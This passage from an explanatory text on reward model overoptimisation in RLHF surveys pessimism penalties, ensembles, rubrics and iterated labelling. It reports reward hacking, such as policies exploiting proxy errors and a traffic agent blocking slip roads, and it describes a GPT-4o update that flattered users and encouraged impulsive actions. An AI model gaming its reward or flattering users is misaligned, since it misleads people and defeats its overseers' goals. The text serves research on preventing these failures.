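A KL limit also allows policies with very different risks. Suppose one policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives a third of the time. Another policy spends 10% of its responses on one that the reference policy gives once in a million times, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Both have a divergence of about 1.1 nats, but the coverage coefficient is 3 for the first policy and about 10,000 for the second. If the typical proxy error on the reference policy's responses is ε = 0.01, the average error is at most 0.017 under the first policy but could be as high as 1 under the second. A KL limit is vulnerable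 to heavy-tailed errors for the same reason.

### How many draws best-of-N can use

In best-of-N, the only setting is the number of draws. Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the result falls short of any comparison policy whose coverage coefficient is C. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and N is large enough, the loss is at most a constant times

C × log(1/ε)/N + √N × ε.

The part that falls with N reflects the chance that none of the N draws is as good as the comparison policy's responses. The part that grows with N comes from the proxy's errors, which average at most √N × ε over best-of-N's responses because best-of-N's own coverage coefficient is at most N.

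With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and leaving out the constant, the bound is:

| N | Too few good draws | Proxy error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 440 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best N gives a bound of 0.31, about ten times the √C × ε = 0.03 that Huang and colleagues' limit for all algorithms allows. They also prove that the gap is real, because for any N there are problems with modest coverage in which best-of-N loses an amount proportional to ε^⅔, ignoring logarithms. If ε falls by a factor of 1,000, this loss falls only by a factor of 100.

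Best-of-N does much better when no response is far more likely under the comparison policy than under the reference policy. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and the reference policy is right one time in ten. A policy that keeps only the right answers makes each of them ten times as likely. The chance of missing a good answer then falls exponentially with N, and the bound at N = 46 is only about 0.08.

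In either case, the best N depends on the prompt. An easy question might need ten draws, while a hard one might need thousands. A developer who has only the proxy cannot tell when more draws start to do harm.

### Pessimism with a χ² penalty

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of draws from the degree of caution. It aims to sample from the policy that maximises

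average proxy reward − β × ½(C − 1),

where C is now the coverage coefficient of the new policy itself. The quantity C − 1 is known as the χ² divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β),

with λ chosen to make the probabilities add up to one. A response that scores below λ is never given. Above λ, the weight grows in proportion to the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

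Gans's example of three responses shows the difference. The proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, but the third, which the reference policy gives only 2% of the time, is actually the worst. With β = 0.072, λ is 0.48. The second response drops to zero probability, the first becomes 1.95 times as likely, and the third becomes 2.23 times as likely, which raises its share to 4.5%. The average true reward is then 0.878, while no KL penalty in this example raises that average above about 0.862. The policy still fails if β is too small. At β = 0.001, it gives the worst response 42% of the time, and below 0.0004 it gives only that response.

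The algorithm approximates this policy without training a new model:

1. Draw N responses from the reference policy, score them, and use the scores to estimate λ.
2. Compute each response's weight, (r̂(y) − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative.
3. Go through draws from the reference policy one at a time, and accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
4. Return the first accepted response. If none is accepted, return one further draw.

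This needs a number of draws roughly proportional to 1/β, whereas simulating a KL penalty the same way can need exp(1/β). For β = 0.1, that is about 10 draws compared with 22,000, ignoring other factors.

Huang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the loss is at most

√C × ε + β × C + ε²/β,

where C again refers to the comparison policy. Once N is large enough, this limit does not depend on N. Further draws make the sampling more accurate, but they don't push the policy towards the proxy's maximum. The true reward can still fall somewhat if it began above what the bound guarantees.

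Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal, and the loss then matches the best that any algorithm can guarantee, up to a constant. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the right β is 0.0032 and the bound is 0.09. But choosing this β requires knowing the proxy's error and the coverage of good responses, and a developer cannot observe either directly. If β is ten times too large or too small, the bound rises to 0.35, slightly worse than the bound for best-of-N with its ideal N.

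The experiments used school-level maths problems (GSM8K), maths and chemistry questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and harder maths problems (MATH). Huang and colleagues compared best-of-8,192 with InferenceTimePessimism at its best β. For one small language model, Phi-3-Mini, accuracy changed by these percentages relative to a single draw:

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
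|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point for GSM8K, 4 for MATH and 5 to 6 for MMLU, so many of the differences could be due to chance. Pessimism's clearest gain is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-N gave worse answers than a single draw. With the two best reward models for GSM8K, pessimism had no advantage. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the answers are either right or wrong, the case where best-of-N already has a good guarantee. The comparison also favours pessimism, because they tuned β but kept N fixed at a large value.

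### Ensembles and the errors they share

The χ² penalty depends only on how rare a response is, so it treats equally rare responses alike even if the proxy's score for one is much less certain. To estimate the uncertainty of each score, developers train an ensemble of several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores: their average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five models score a familiar response and an odd one, and the multiple is 0.5:

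| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Odd | 3.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 1.5 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

The odd response has the higher average score because one model greatly overrates it, but the two cautious rules select the familiar response. If all five models scored the odd response at 1.2, every rule would select it.

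The researchers used ensembles of five small reward models, a gold model with 7 billion parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion. In one version they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. For proxies with 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold score of best-of-12,500 above that of the typical single model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation within that range, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy.

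Reinforcement learning was harder to restrain. The cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably.

The reward models in the ensemble also disagreed more as the policies moved towards outputs that the models scored differently. With clean labels, disagreement almost tripled while a policy trained on the average score. With noisy labels, it grew by about 150% when the policy trained on the average, but only 20% when the score included a deduction for variance. Ensembles of four and five models worked about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

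All five models started from the same pre-trained network and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in the initial values of the last layer and the order of the data. Such models can disagree where the data don't determine the reward, but they may also all learn the same answer. In the feeding task, five networks could all learn to give a higher reward for moving the spoon further back, because nearly all the data show it approaching from the front.

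*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from separate pre-training runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds beat single reward models. But some reward hacking remained even with separate pre-training, because all the members made similar errors. Adding more members of the same kind cannot fix this, because the models don't disagree when they all make the same mistake.

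Ensembles also take more compute to train and run than a single model. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several designs that need less, including one shared network with several output layers and a single model made by averaging the parameters of several others. Averaging reduces the compute needed for scoring, but the averaged model doesn't show how much the original models disagreed.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

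A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the numbers that enter the model's last layer as the features e of a response. Its uncertainty is

b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where M adds up e eᵀ over the responses in the preference data, plus a small constant term, and b sets the width of the margin. A response with familiar features has a small uncertainty. The formula resembles Zhu and colleagues' deduction, and it is cheap because M⁻¹ has to be computed only once.

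M measures how familiar a response is, which can differ from how well the comparisons determine its reward. If every response in the data opens with a greeting, M rates greetings as thoroughly covered, although no comparison shows whether people like them. Zhu and colleagues' matrix avoids this problem because it uses the differences between the responses in each pair. The theorem behind Zhang and colleagues' formula also assumes an infinitely wide network and leaves an additional constant error.

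Their algorithm, AdvPO, looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable last-layer weights within the margin. It applies the same weights to all the policy's responses, which is less cautious than deducting the uncertainty from each response separately. Suppose the only unknown is whether a long answer is worth 1 and a short one −1, or the reverse. If a policy gives each answer half the time, taking the worst case for each answer separately gives an average of −1. But no single set of weights makes both answers bad, so the true average is 0 either way.

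AdvPO also subtracts the score of a reference response under the same weights, so only uncertainty about the difference between the two scores counts. The reference can be a good human answer or a response from the starting policy.

In tests with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, the uncertainty rose as the proxy and gold scores moved apart. On summaries, it tracked the gap better than an ensemble of three smaller reward models, and adding two more did not fix the ensemble. Zhang and colleagues then trained policies on real human preferences, and used GPT-4 together with human judges to compare the results:

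| AdvPO against | Dialogue, wins–losses | Summaries, wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31%–20% | 75%–18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 36%–25% | 55%–39% |
| Ensemble of three smaller models | 43%–31% | 77%–20% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 37%–31% | 74%–17% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. On summaries, much of AdvPO's advantage came from the reference responses. Its lead over PPO fell from 57 points to 16 when PPO used them too, and AdvPO beat a version of itself without them by 57 points. The 16-point lead is better evidence of how much pessimism itself helps.

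### Keeping to supported tokens

Deducting reward for uncertainty can also distort the scores of familiar responses. Dai and colleagues designed Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO) to leave those scores unchanged and penalise only unsupported tokens, which never follow the preceding text in the proxy's training data.

BSPO trains one network to predict both the reward and the next token in the preference data. During reinforcement learning, a second network estimates the value of each partial response. BSPO trains this second network in the usual way after a supported token, but sets the value to the lowest possible return after an unsupported one. This also lowers the estimated value of earlier choices that tend to lead to unsupported tokens.

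Dai and colleagues prove that this procedure improves the policy at every step until it reaches the best policy, as measured by the proxy, that uses only supported tokens. The proxy still scores some supported responses wrongly, so the policy could exploit those errors. The test of support is also yes-or-no, so a token that follows a given text once in 10,000 cases counts as fully supported, and a response can combine many such tokens.

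In the experiments, a gold model based on an 8-billion-parameter language model supplied the labels for three proxies of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters. With BSPO, the gold score kept rising alongside the proxy score for all three, and unsupported tokens stayed rare. Most of the alternatives, including ensembles of four reward models, overoptimised.

BSPO also avoided overoptimisation at KL divergences where policies with an ordinary KL penalty had already become worse. Dai and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the region near the reference policy and the region where the proxy is accurate. A strict KL limit excludes supported responses that the reference policy rarely gives, while a loose one admits unsupported responses. BSPO has no good option when a prompt is so unfamiliar that it has no supported response. The main tests also used a gold model, whose judgements are more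 consistent than people's.

### Penalising unfamiliar states

When an agent takes many steps, a limit on its actions may not limit where it ends up. Suppose the reference policy moves left or right along a line with equal probability, while a new policy moves right 55% of the time. The divergence is only 0.005 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, the new policy is on average 100 places to the right, a position that the reference policy reaches or passes about once in 1,300 attempts.

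*Correlated Proxies* reports a similar effect in a simulator of people with diabetes, where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy took similar actions at each step but led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The paper also proves that almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can guarantee a minimum true reward in general.

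Its alternative is a χ² penalty on how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. The guarantee requires the proxy and true rewards to have a positive correlation ρ under the reference policy. Measure each in standard deviations from its average there. The proxy U can then be split into a part that follows the true reward V and an unrelated part W:

U = ρV + √(1 − ρ²) × W.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average of W by at most √χ². Rearranging gives

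gain in V ≥ (1/ρ) × [gain in U − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)].

With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward might fall.

Visit frequencies are hard to calculate, so the researchers train a classifier to distinguish the states and actions of the two policies, and use its output to estimate the penalty. They tested the method in four simulated environments with flawed proxies. In the traffic simulator, for example, the proxy was average speed, and the unrestrained policy blocked the slip roads so that cars already on the motorway could move faster. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose:

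| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

For glucose, the gain came mostly from penalising states rather than from using χ², since a KL penalty on states and actions reached −48.9. For tomatoes, the KL version reached only 6.86, so the form of the penalty mattered more. The χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement available from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a developer normally cannot do.

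For a chatbot that gives one reply to one prompt, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising states. The two differ once a language model works as an agent over many steps. In the single-reply setting, the χ² penalty raised the gold score from 16.37 to 16.94, and the KL penalty raised it to 16.81.

### What caution gives up

How much good behaviour a penalty excludes depends on what it counts as unfamiliar. On the two drivers' route, a penalty on unfamiliar whole trips would rule out the best trip, worth 17 points. A penalty on unfamiliar legs would allow that trip, but it would also allow the 5-point trip that the rival proxy scores highest. The guarantee from *Correlated Proxies* does not apply to the rival proxy, because its scores for the four legs have a correlation of −1 with the true scores.

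When good behaviour requires new inputs, the amount of reward lost through caution depends on the assumed form of the reward. For the robot whose judge compared only speeds 1, 2 and 3, if the reward can only be proportional to speed, the margin of error at speed 10 is small, and even a pessimistic robot runs at full speed. If the reward may also include the square and cube of speed, the margin is unlimited and the pessimistic robot stays at speed 3. By staying there instead of running at speed 10, it gets 7 less reward if the true reward is r = v, but 5.6 more if the true reward is the cubic that falls to −2.6 at speed 10. Changing the penalty cannot help determine which of these two rewards is correct.

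## Obtaining data near the optimum

New data can show a developer which of two rewards is correct, which caution alone cannot do. For the robot, one comparison between speeds 3 and 10 would almost be enough, because a judge picks speed 10 in 99.9% of trials if the true reward is r = v and in 0.4% if it is the cubic. Labels are therefore most useful on the behaviour that a strong optimiser will reach, but suboptimal data rarely contain such behaviour.

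### Where accuracy matters most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse how the harm from a reward error depends on where in the reward range it occurs. They define the true reward of a response as its rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt, scaled evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A policy's average true reward then equals its win rate against the reference policy. They also assume that the proxy reward u depends only on the true reward and is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the proxy can only rearrange the ranks.

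Under a KL penalty with coefficient τ (β in the paper), the ideal policy weights each response by exp(u/τ). Let g(u) be the true reward of responses with proxy reward u. Theorem 1 then gives

average true reward = ∫₀¹ g(u) exp(u/τ) du / ∫₀¹ exp(u/τ) du.

The proxy's errors affect the average true reward but not the KL divergence, which depends on τ. Errors on the highest-scoring responses affect the average most. With τ = 0.1, a response that scores 1 gets about 8,100 times the weight of one that scores 0.1.

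Suppose a proxy is right about the worst 90% of responses but reverses the order of the best 10%. It scores the best response 0.9 and a response at the 90th percentile 1, so g(u) = u up to 0.9 and 1.9 − u above that. The last column shows the opposite case, a proxy that ranks the best 10% correctly and reverses everything else:

| Penalty τ | KL divergence | Correct proxy | Best 10% reversed | Worst 90% reversed |
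|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 nats | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 nats | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 nats | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

When the proxy ranks the best 10% of outputs in reverse order, it looks almost perfect under weak optimisation. As optimisation gets stronger, the true reward peaks at about 0.925 and then declines towards 0.9, much like the curves OpenAI measured with a gold model. When the proxy instead reverses the worst 90%, the policy does badly under weak optimisation and almost perfectly under strong optimisation. Accuracy on the best outputs is therefore decisive only when the optimiser is strong enough to reach them.

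Zhang and colleagues conclude that ranking the high-quality responses correctly is sufficient to guide reinforcement learning. Their conclusion depends on scores being evenly spread. If the best 10% of responses occupy the top 10% of scores, no bad response can score that high. Real proxies have no such restriction. Suppose a proxy orders 99% of responses perfectly but scores the worst 1% above all of them. The average true reward is 0.81 at τ = 0.1, 0.78 at τ = 0.05 and only 0.37 at τ = 0.01, even though the proxy ranks every pair of good responses correctly. Useful data near the optimum must therefore include both excellent responses and bad ones that the proxy overrates.

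Ordinary preference data contain few comparisons between two excellent responses. If the reference policy writes both responses in a pair, both are among its best 10% in one pair out of 100, and among its best 1% in one out of 10,000. With a correct proxy and τ = 0.01, the optimised policy draws 63% of its responses from that best 1%, but a dataset of 30,000 pairs would contain only about three comparisons within it. Those few labels would also be noisy, because two excellent responses have similar true rewards and the judge's choice between them is nearly random.

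### Examples from stronger models

A stronger model can write excellent responses much faster than a developer can find them among the reference policy's outputs. But if every comparison pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's, any feature typical of the strong model's answers predicts the winner. A reward model could learn to reward the strong model's headings or frequent phrases, as the model in the cube experiment learned to reward redness.

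Even comparisons between two strong answers may not transfer. Zhang and colleagues trained three reward models on health questions. One learned from pairs of answers by the policy's own starting model, which had 8 billion parameters. Another learned from pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, and the third learned from both sets. GPT-4.1 labelled all the pairs. It also judged how often each resulting policy beat Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the starting model. HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers against criteria written by experts, gave a second measure:

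| Source of the compared answers | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's starting model | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

The better answers alone produced a worse policy. Adding them to the policy's own answers raised the win rate but left the HealthBench score unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that the better answers led the reward model to reward superficial features that GPT-4.1 favours. Feature coverage may be another reason, because two Gemini answers rarely differ in the basic mistakes that a weaker model makes, so comparing them reveals little about how much those mistakes matter.

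The experiment used only 5,000 prompts. Zhang and colleagues note that other developers have trained good reward models on strong models' answers, using up to 20 million samples. Few specialised fields have that much data.

### Rubrics that separate great answers

A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for a particular prompt. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. Attractive headings don't raise the reward unless a criterion mentions them. This makes it safer to learn from another model's answers, because the criteria can cover what makes those answers good and leave out their style.

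The same restriction produces ties. One prompt describes a girl with pain near the eye, chills and double vision, and asks for the likely diagnosis. Two answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified a blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20 on the initial rubric, although only one recommended an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. After GPT-4.1 compared the answers and added criteria, including one for the scan, they scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

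Zhang and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric from the prompt alone.
2. The current rubric scores a pool of answers by strong models.
3. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers, identifies what distinguishes them, and revises the rubric accordingly.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with the revised rubric.

The procedure spends its effort on the top of the range, where the theorem puts the largest weights. To test whether this matters, the researchers varied the answers that GPT-4.1 compared. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the diverse pool drew on 16 leading models. The first two columns of results are for health questions. The last two show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's own preference between two answers, either from Qwen3-8B (strong pairs) or from the starting model (weak pairs):

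| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench | Agreement, strong pairs | Agreement, weak pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| 1 good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| 1 great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| 4 great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| 4 great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Ties count as errors, so agreement below 50% does not mean that a rubric was worse than guessing. One good pair and one great pair give the cleanest comparison, since both involve a single revision. The great pair did better on health questions and improved agreement mainly on strong pairs, as the theory predicts. The benefit of diversity is less clear, since diversity raised the win rate by 3 points but did not improve agreement on strong pairs. In finance, the win rate rose from 37.2% with the initial rubrics to 48.9% with four great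 pairs and 49.6% with diverse ones.

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged which answers won. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both tasks to isolate the effect of the answers it compared, but this means that the win rate partly measures agreement with the model that wrote the rubrics. The gain on HealthBench is better evidence because other people wrote the benchmark's criteria.

Refining the rubrics delayed overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on those refined with a single pair peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the most refined rubrics kept their gains much longer before declining. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. They argue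 that reward models remain useful for tasks such as counselling and fiction, where much of what people value is hard to list.

### Labelling the policy's own responses

Strong models supply excellent answers, but they don't supply the particular bad answers that a policy finds by exploiting its proxy. The policy itself does. Developers can therefore repeat the whole process:

1. The current policy writes pairs of responses.
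2. Judges choose the better response in each pair.
3. Developers retrain the reward model, usually on the old and new comparisons together.
4. They optimise a policy against the new reward model, then return to step 1.

The coverage coefficient C shows why this should help. When the data come from the policy itself, C = 1 and the average proxy error on its responses is at most ε. The next policy moves away again, but over a shorter distance. At the probability ratio of exp(25) that Ye and colleagues cited, a single round gives no useful bound on the error. If five rounds covered that distance in equal steps, each would have C = exp(5), or about 148, and the average error would be at most about 0.12, provided the reward model reached ε = 0.01 again in every round.

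Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this loop. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxies had 70 or 160 million. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, if the policy restarted from the original model each round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergences. Most methods gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed a small amount of overoptimisation.

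Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Some of that advantage comes from having more data, since the fourth reward model learned from four times as many comparisons as the first. But a reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also led to better results than the first round's model, which learned from the same number, so it also matters where the comparisons come from.

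Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by starting each round from the original model. When they continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised in the early rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. By then its answers had lost much of their variety, so even a better reward model had few alternatives to reinforce.

Restarting training after each round of data collection takes a lot of compute. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared training schedules using a language model with 9 billion parameters and simulated judges. Its periodic method retrained the reward model and the policy from scratch after every 25,600 choices, on all the data so far. Reaching 200,000 choices takes about eight rounds, so the reward models process 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 batches in total, compared with 8 if developers train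 only once. Halving the interval roughly doubles that total, but shorter intervals gave better policies.

Asghari and colleagues avoid this by adjusting both models slightly after every 64 choices. Earlier algorithms of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed, so fresh labels alone were not enough to make training stable. Asghari and colleagues' reward model predicts the probability p that response A beats response B, and training reinforces A with strength p − ½ and B with strength ½ − p. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number to both strengths. They do not explain why this works. One plausible reason is that the original strengths add up to zero, so nothing stops both responses from becoming less likely while probability moves to responses nobody has judged, as happens with DPO.

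Their best version also chooses which pairs to label. The reward model has 100 small output networks, and for each prompt the algorithm draws 16 responses and has a judge compare the pair on which these networks disagree most. It selects the uncertain responses that a pessimistic method would avoid, as long as a judge is available to resolve the uncertainty. For a question about the sentiment of a text, comparing "positive" with "Neutral" is informative, but comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." is useless.

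With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched the results of ordinary RLHF with 200,000. The paper also projects that a million choices would match a billion, but that estimate extends a fitted curve far beyond the data. The tenfold saving was measured, but the same simulator supplied the labels and judged the winners, so the experiment could not reveal any way the simulator differs from people.

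Correcting known faults just once is less effective. Baldo and colleagues trained a language model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a separate experiment on fiction, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic". To correct the faults they had found in the counsellor, the researchers added about 15,000 targeted comparisons to the original 30,000 and retrained its reward model. The new policy also overoptimised, mostly by exploiting different faults. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was no help in detecting this, as it hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%.

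This is weaker evidence against relabelling than it may seem, because the researchers built the new pairs automatically from a list of faults and the old reward model's scores, with no psychologist judging them. Their alternative, Dynalize, looks for faults throughout training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses and writes a penalty for any fault that the reward model seems to encourage. A second language model checks every response and deducts 0.5 for each penalty that applies.

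| | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Fiction, best | Fiction, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The scores come from external benchmarks. The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the main counselling results, but two other judges preferred Dynalize too. Dynalize can act only after a habit has appeared in several responses, so it would miss a rare but serious fault.

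### Reweighting old labels

New labels take time and money to collect, so some researchers try to get more out of the old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives more weight to comparisons that resemble the current policy's behaviour, much as Nguyen and colleagues did for DPO. The weight of a comparison is the product of its two responses' probability ratios, π(y)/π_ref(y). Weighting helps when a reward model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, because it determines where the model will be most accurate. In a toy example with a very small network, a policy trained on the original proxy soon stopped improving. Without new labels, three rounds of reweighting and further training brought it close to the optimum.

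Exact weights soon become impractical as the divergence grows. By a common rule of thumb, the effective number of comparisons is the original number divided by the average squared weight, which here is C². At a divergence of 5 nats, C is at least 148, so 100,000 comparisons are equivalent to no more than about five. In Ackermann and colleagues' own guarantee, the limit on the excess loss also grows in proportion to the largest weight but shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so if the largest weight increases tenfold, keeping the same limit requires 100 times as much data.

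They therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001 in their language model experiments, so that even a ratio of exp(25) becomes a weight of only 1.03. They also retrain the reward model only once every 100,000 training samples, and from then on measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one. They reason that the new reward model should be accurate near the current policy.

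A gold model judged how often each policy's summaries beat the reference summaries:

| Policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 89.6% |

The gains are large, but most of them may not come from the weighting. In a separate test with the smallest policy, ordinary training had a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty, without changing the reward model, raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. That further gain of about 4 points comes from a single training run, and results in the main experiment varied by 2 or 3 points between runs. The flattened weights are also so close to 1 that it is unclear how much of this gain they explain.

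Reweighting the data cannot add information about responses that are missing from it. For example, if nobody compared speed 10 with anything, there is no comparison to give more weight to.

### Reward models that read the policy's internal states

A reward model normally takes only the text of a response as input. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) also give it the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes the text. They found that these states were more alike for two responses with the same preference label than for two with different labels, especially in the later layers. Hidden states therefore carry some information about quality, and they change as the policy changes.

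The R2M method adds a small module that combines the hidden states with the reward model's own summary of the response. At first the score depends on the summary alone, and the hidden states gain influence as training continues. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and trains on them as a preferred and rejected pair. An extra loss term spreads out the scores when the responses to a prompt all score about the same. R2M updates only the new module and the final scoring layer, which keeps the compute low.

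With a policy of 8 billion parameters, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, from 30.2% to 38.2%, or from 28.4% to 34.5% after adjusting for length. On summaries, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI, rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the length-adjusted win rate to 25.4%, so the method depends on their content.

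R2M produces its own labels, however, so it can reinforce its own mistakes. If the reward model for the feeding robot scored a spoon behind the head above one at the mouth, training on its own ranking would make that error worse. Huang and colleagues' results include a sign of this danger. When they updated the scoring layer using self-made labels and no hidden states, the chatbot improved slightly, but the win rate on summaries fell from 75.3% to 66.9%.

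*AERO* (2026) describes a more cautious method. When an ensemble of reward models disagrees about a pair, a trusted judge labels it. When the ensemble agrees, its own label trains the policy but never the reward models, on the grounds that learning from their own guesses would gradually corrupt them. Errors that the whole ensemble shares still reach the policy.

### When fresh feedback is the problem

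All these methods assume that the labels reflect what people want. In April 2025, OpenAI found that plentiful feedback on a current model's responses could make the model worse. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

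The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI says that these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that they can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the new reward and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

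Individually harmless changes to a reward can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. The honest answer has the higher combined score as long as the ratings make up less than 57% of the total weight. One change that shifts 30% of the weight to the ratings leaves the honest answer ahead, but a second change of the same size brings the ratings to 60% and gives the flattering answer the higher score.

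OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model looked good, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Such trials rely partly on the same thumbs ratings, so they could share the reward's bias towards agreeable answers. None of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user data. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over such concerns even when the measurements look good.

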